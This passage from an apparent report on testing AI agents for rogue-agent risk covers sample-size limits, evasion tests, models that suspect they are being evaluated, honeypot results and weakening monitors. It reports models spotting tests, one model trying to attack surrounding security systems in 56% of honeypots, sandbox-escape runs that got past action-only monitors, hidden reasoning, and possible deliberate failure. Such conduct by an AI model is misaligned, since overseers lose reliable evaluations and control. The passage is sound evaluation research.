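A handful of difficult challenges can't establish that an agent is incapable. METR used eight open-ended challenges in its spring assessment. An agent that failed eight out of eight independent challenges could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. A success rate that high would be dangerous if a plan needed only one success in many tries. Reviewers can learn more from so few runs by reading the transcripts to see why the agent failed. An agent that made a careless slip near the end is much closer to success than one that never understood what the defenders were doing.

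Testers also have to avoid teaching criminals or future models how to evade detection, which a detailed account of how an agent stayed hidden could do. Irregular's reports give evasion scores, which are enough to follow a trend, without explaining how to reproduce the successes. Withholding such details conflicts somewhat with the openness Cotra wants, though Cotra accepts that openness can't be complete. METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. For evasion tests, testers could publish the conditions, the kind of defender and the results, and let trusted outside reviewers read the transcripts.

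### Models that suspect a test

A newer difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, a large test can provide no more evidence than a small one. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 500 independent runs. Normally we could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.6%. But if the model wrote that it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 20 runs remain, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 14%. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test may still act as it would anywhere else. But a model could also suspect a test without writing that down, so fewer than 20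 of the runs may be free of suspicion.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which combined very hard tasks with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That could be a great improvement in alignment, but some of the difference may come from Astra recognising the honeypot. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models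 increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

If a model suspects it is being tested, that makes tests of what it chooses to do less reliable, more so than tests of what it can do. An agent instructed to avoid a monitor can try its hardest even if it knows the exercise is artificial, though it might also fail on purpose. Evasion tests are therefore less vulnerable to this objection than honeypots, although people raise it against both.

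Developers can make the simulated tools and data more consistent, since oddities reveal that a scenario is a test. They can also rely less on staged tests. AIAIAI.FYI lists OpenAI's other methods as monitoring during training and internal use, and agents that search for misbehaviour. Developers can also have a person play the rogue agent, as METR's researcher did inside Anthropic. That person has no reason to fail on purpose, though the result measures the quality of the monitors rather than the model's ability.

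These alternatives depend on monitoring, which is getting harder. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Irregular's evasion scores barely changed between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, so progress may differ between kinds of evasion. METR concluded in the spring that models would find it very hard to fool monitors, but that conclusion depended on the models having to write out their plans. If models have less need to do so now, testers need to repeat the evasion tests with each major model, including with monitors that can't read its reasoning.

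### What each test can contribute

Developers can start with cheap general tests and add replication and evasion tests as a model gets close to passing the general ones. Leading models should get these additional tests now, because their horizons are too long to rule out many of the shorter plans. The table relates each kind of test to the factors in the risk formula: the chance that an agent attempts a plan (*a*), could carry it out unopposed (*u*) and would still succeed against opposition (*o*). None of the tests measures *c*, the chance that success would be catastrophic.

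| Test | Factor | What a pass would mean | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | *u* | The agent can probably do technical work of that length if nobody interferes | It probably can't carry out a longer plan that nobody can divide up, if it had enough tokens and a good scaffold |
| Separate replication tasks | *u* | It can do the steps, but may be unable to combine them | It can't use any route that needs the failed step |
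| End-to-end replication | *u* | It can spread to targets as weak as those in the test | It probably can't yet spread by that route, though an easier one may exist |
| Undefended cyber range | *u* | It can take over a similar network if nobody responds | The network's design may be enough to stop it |
| Evasion test or defended range | *o* | It can beat defenders of that quality | Those defenders can probably stop it, if it tried its best and the test had enough runs |
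| Honeypot | *a* | It did not take the bait, which is weak reassurance if it suspected a test | It will attempt forbidden actions in at least some conditions |
| Person acting as a rogue agent | *o* | A skilled person can beat the monitors, so a capable enough model might too | The monitors can stop someone with that person's skill and knowledge |
| Company-wide assessment | *a*, *u* and *o* | The assessors judge the risk low, which is reassuring only if their methods would have revealed a higher one | The company needs stronger safeguards or less capable agents in use |
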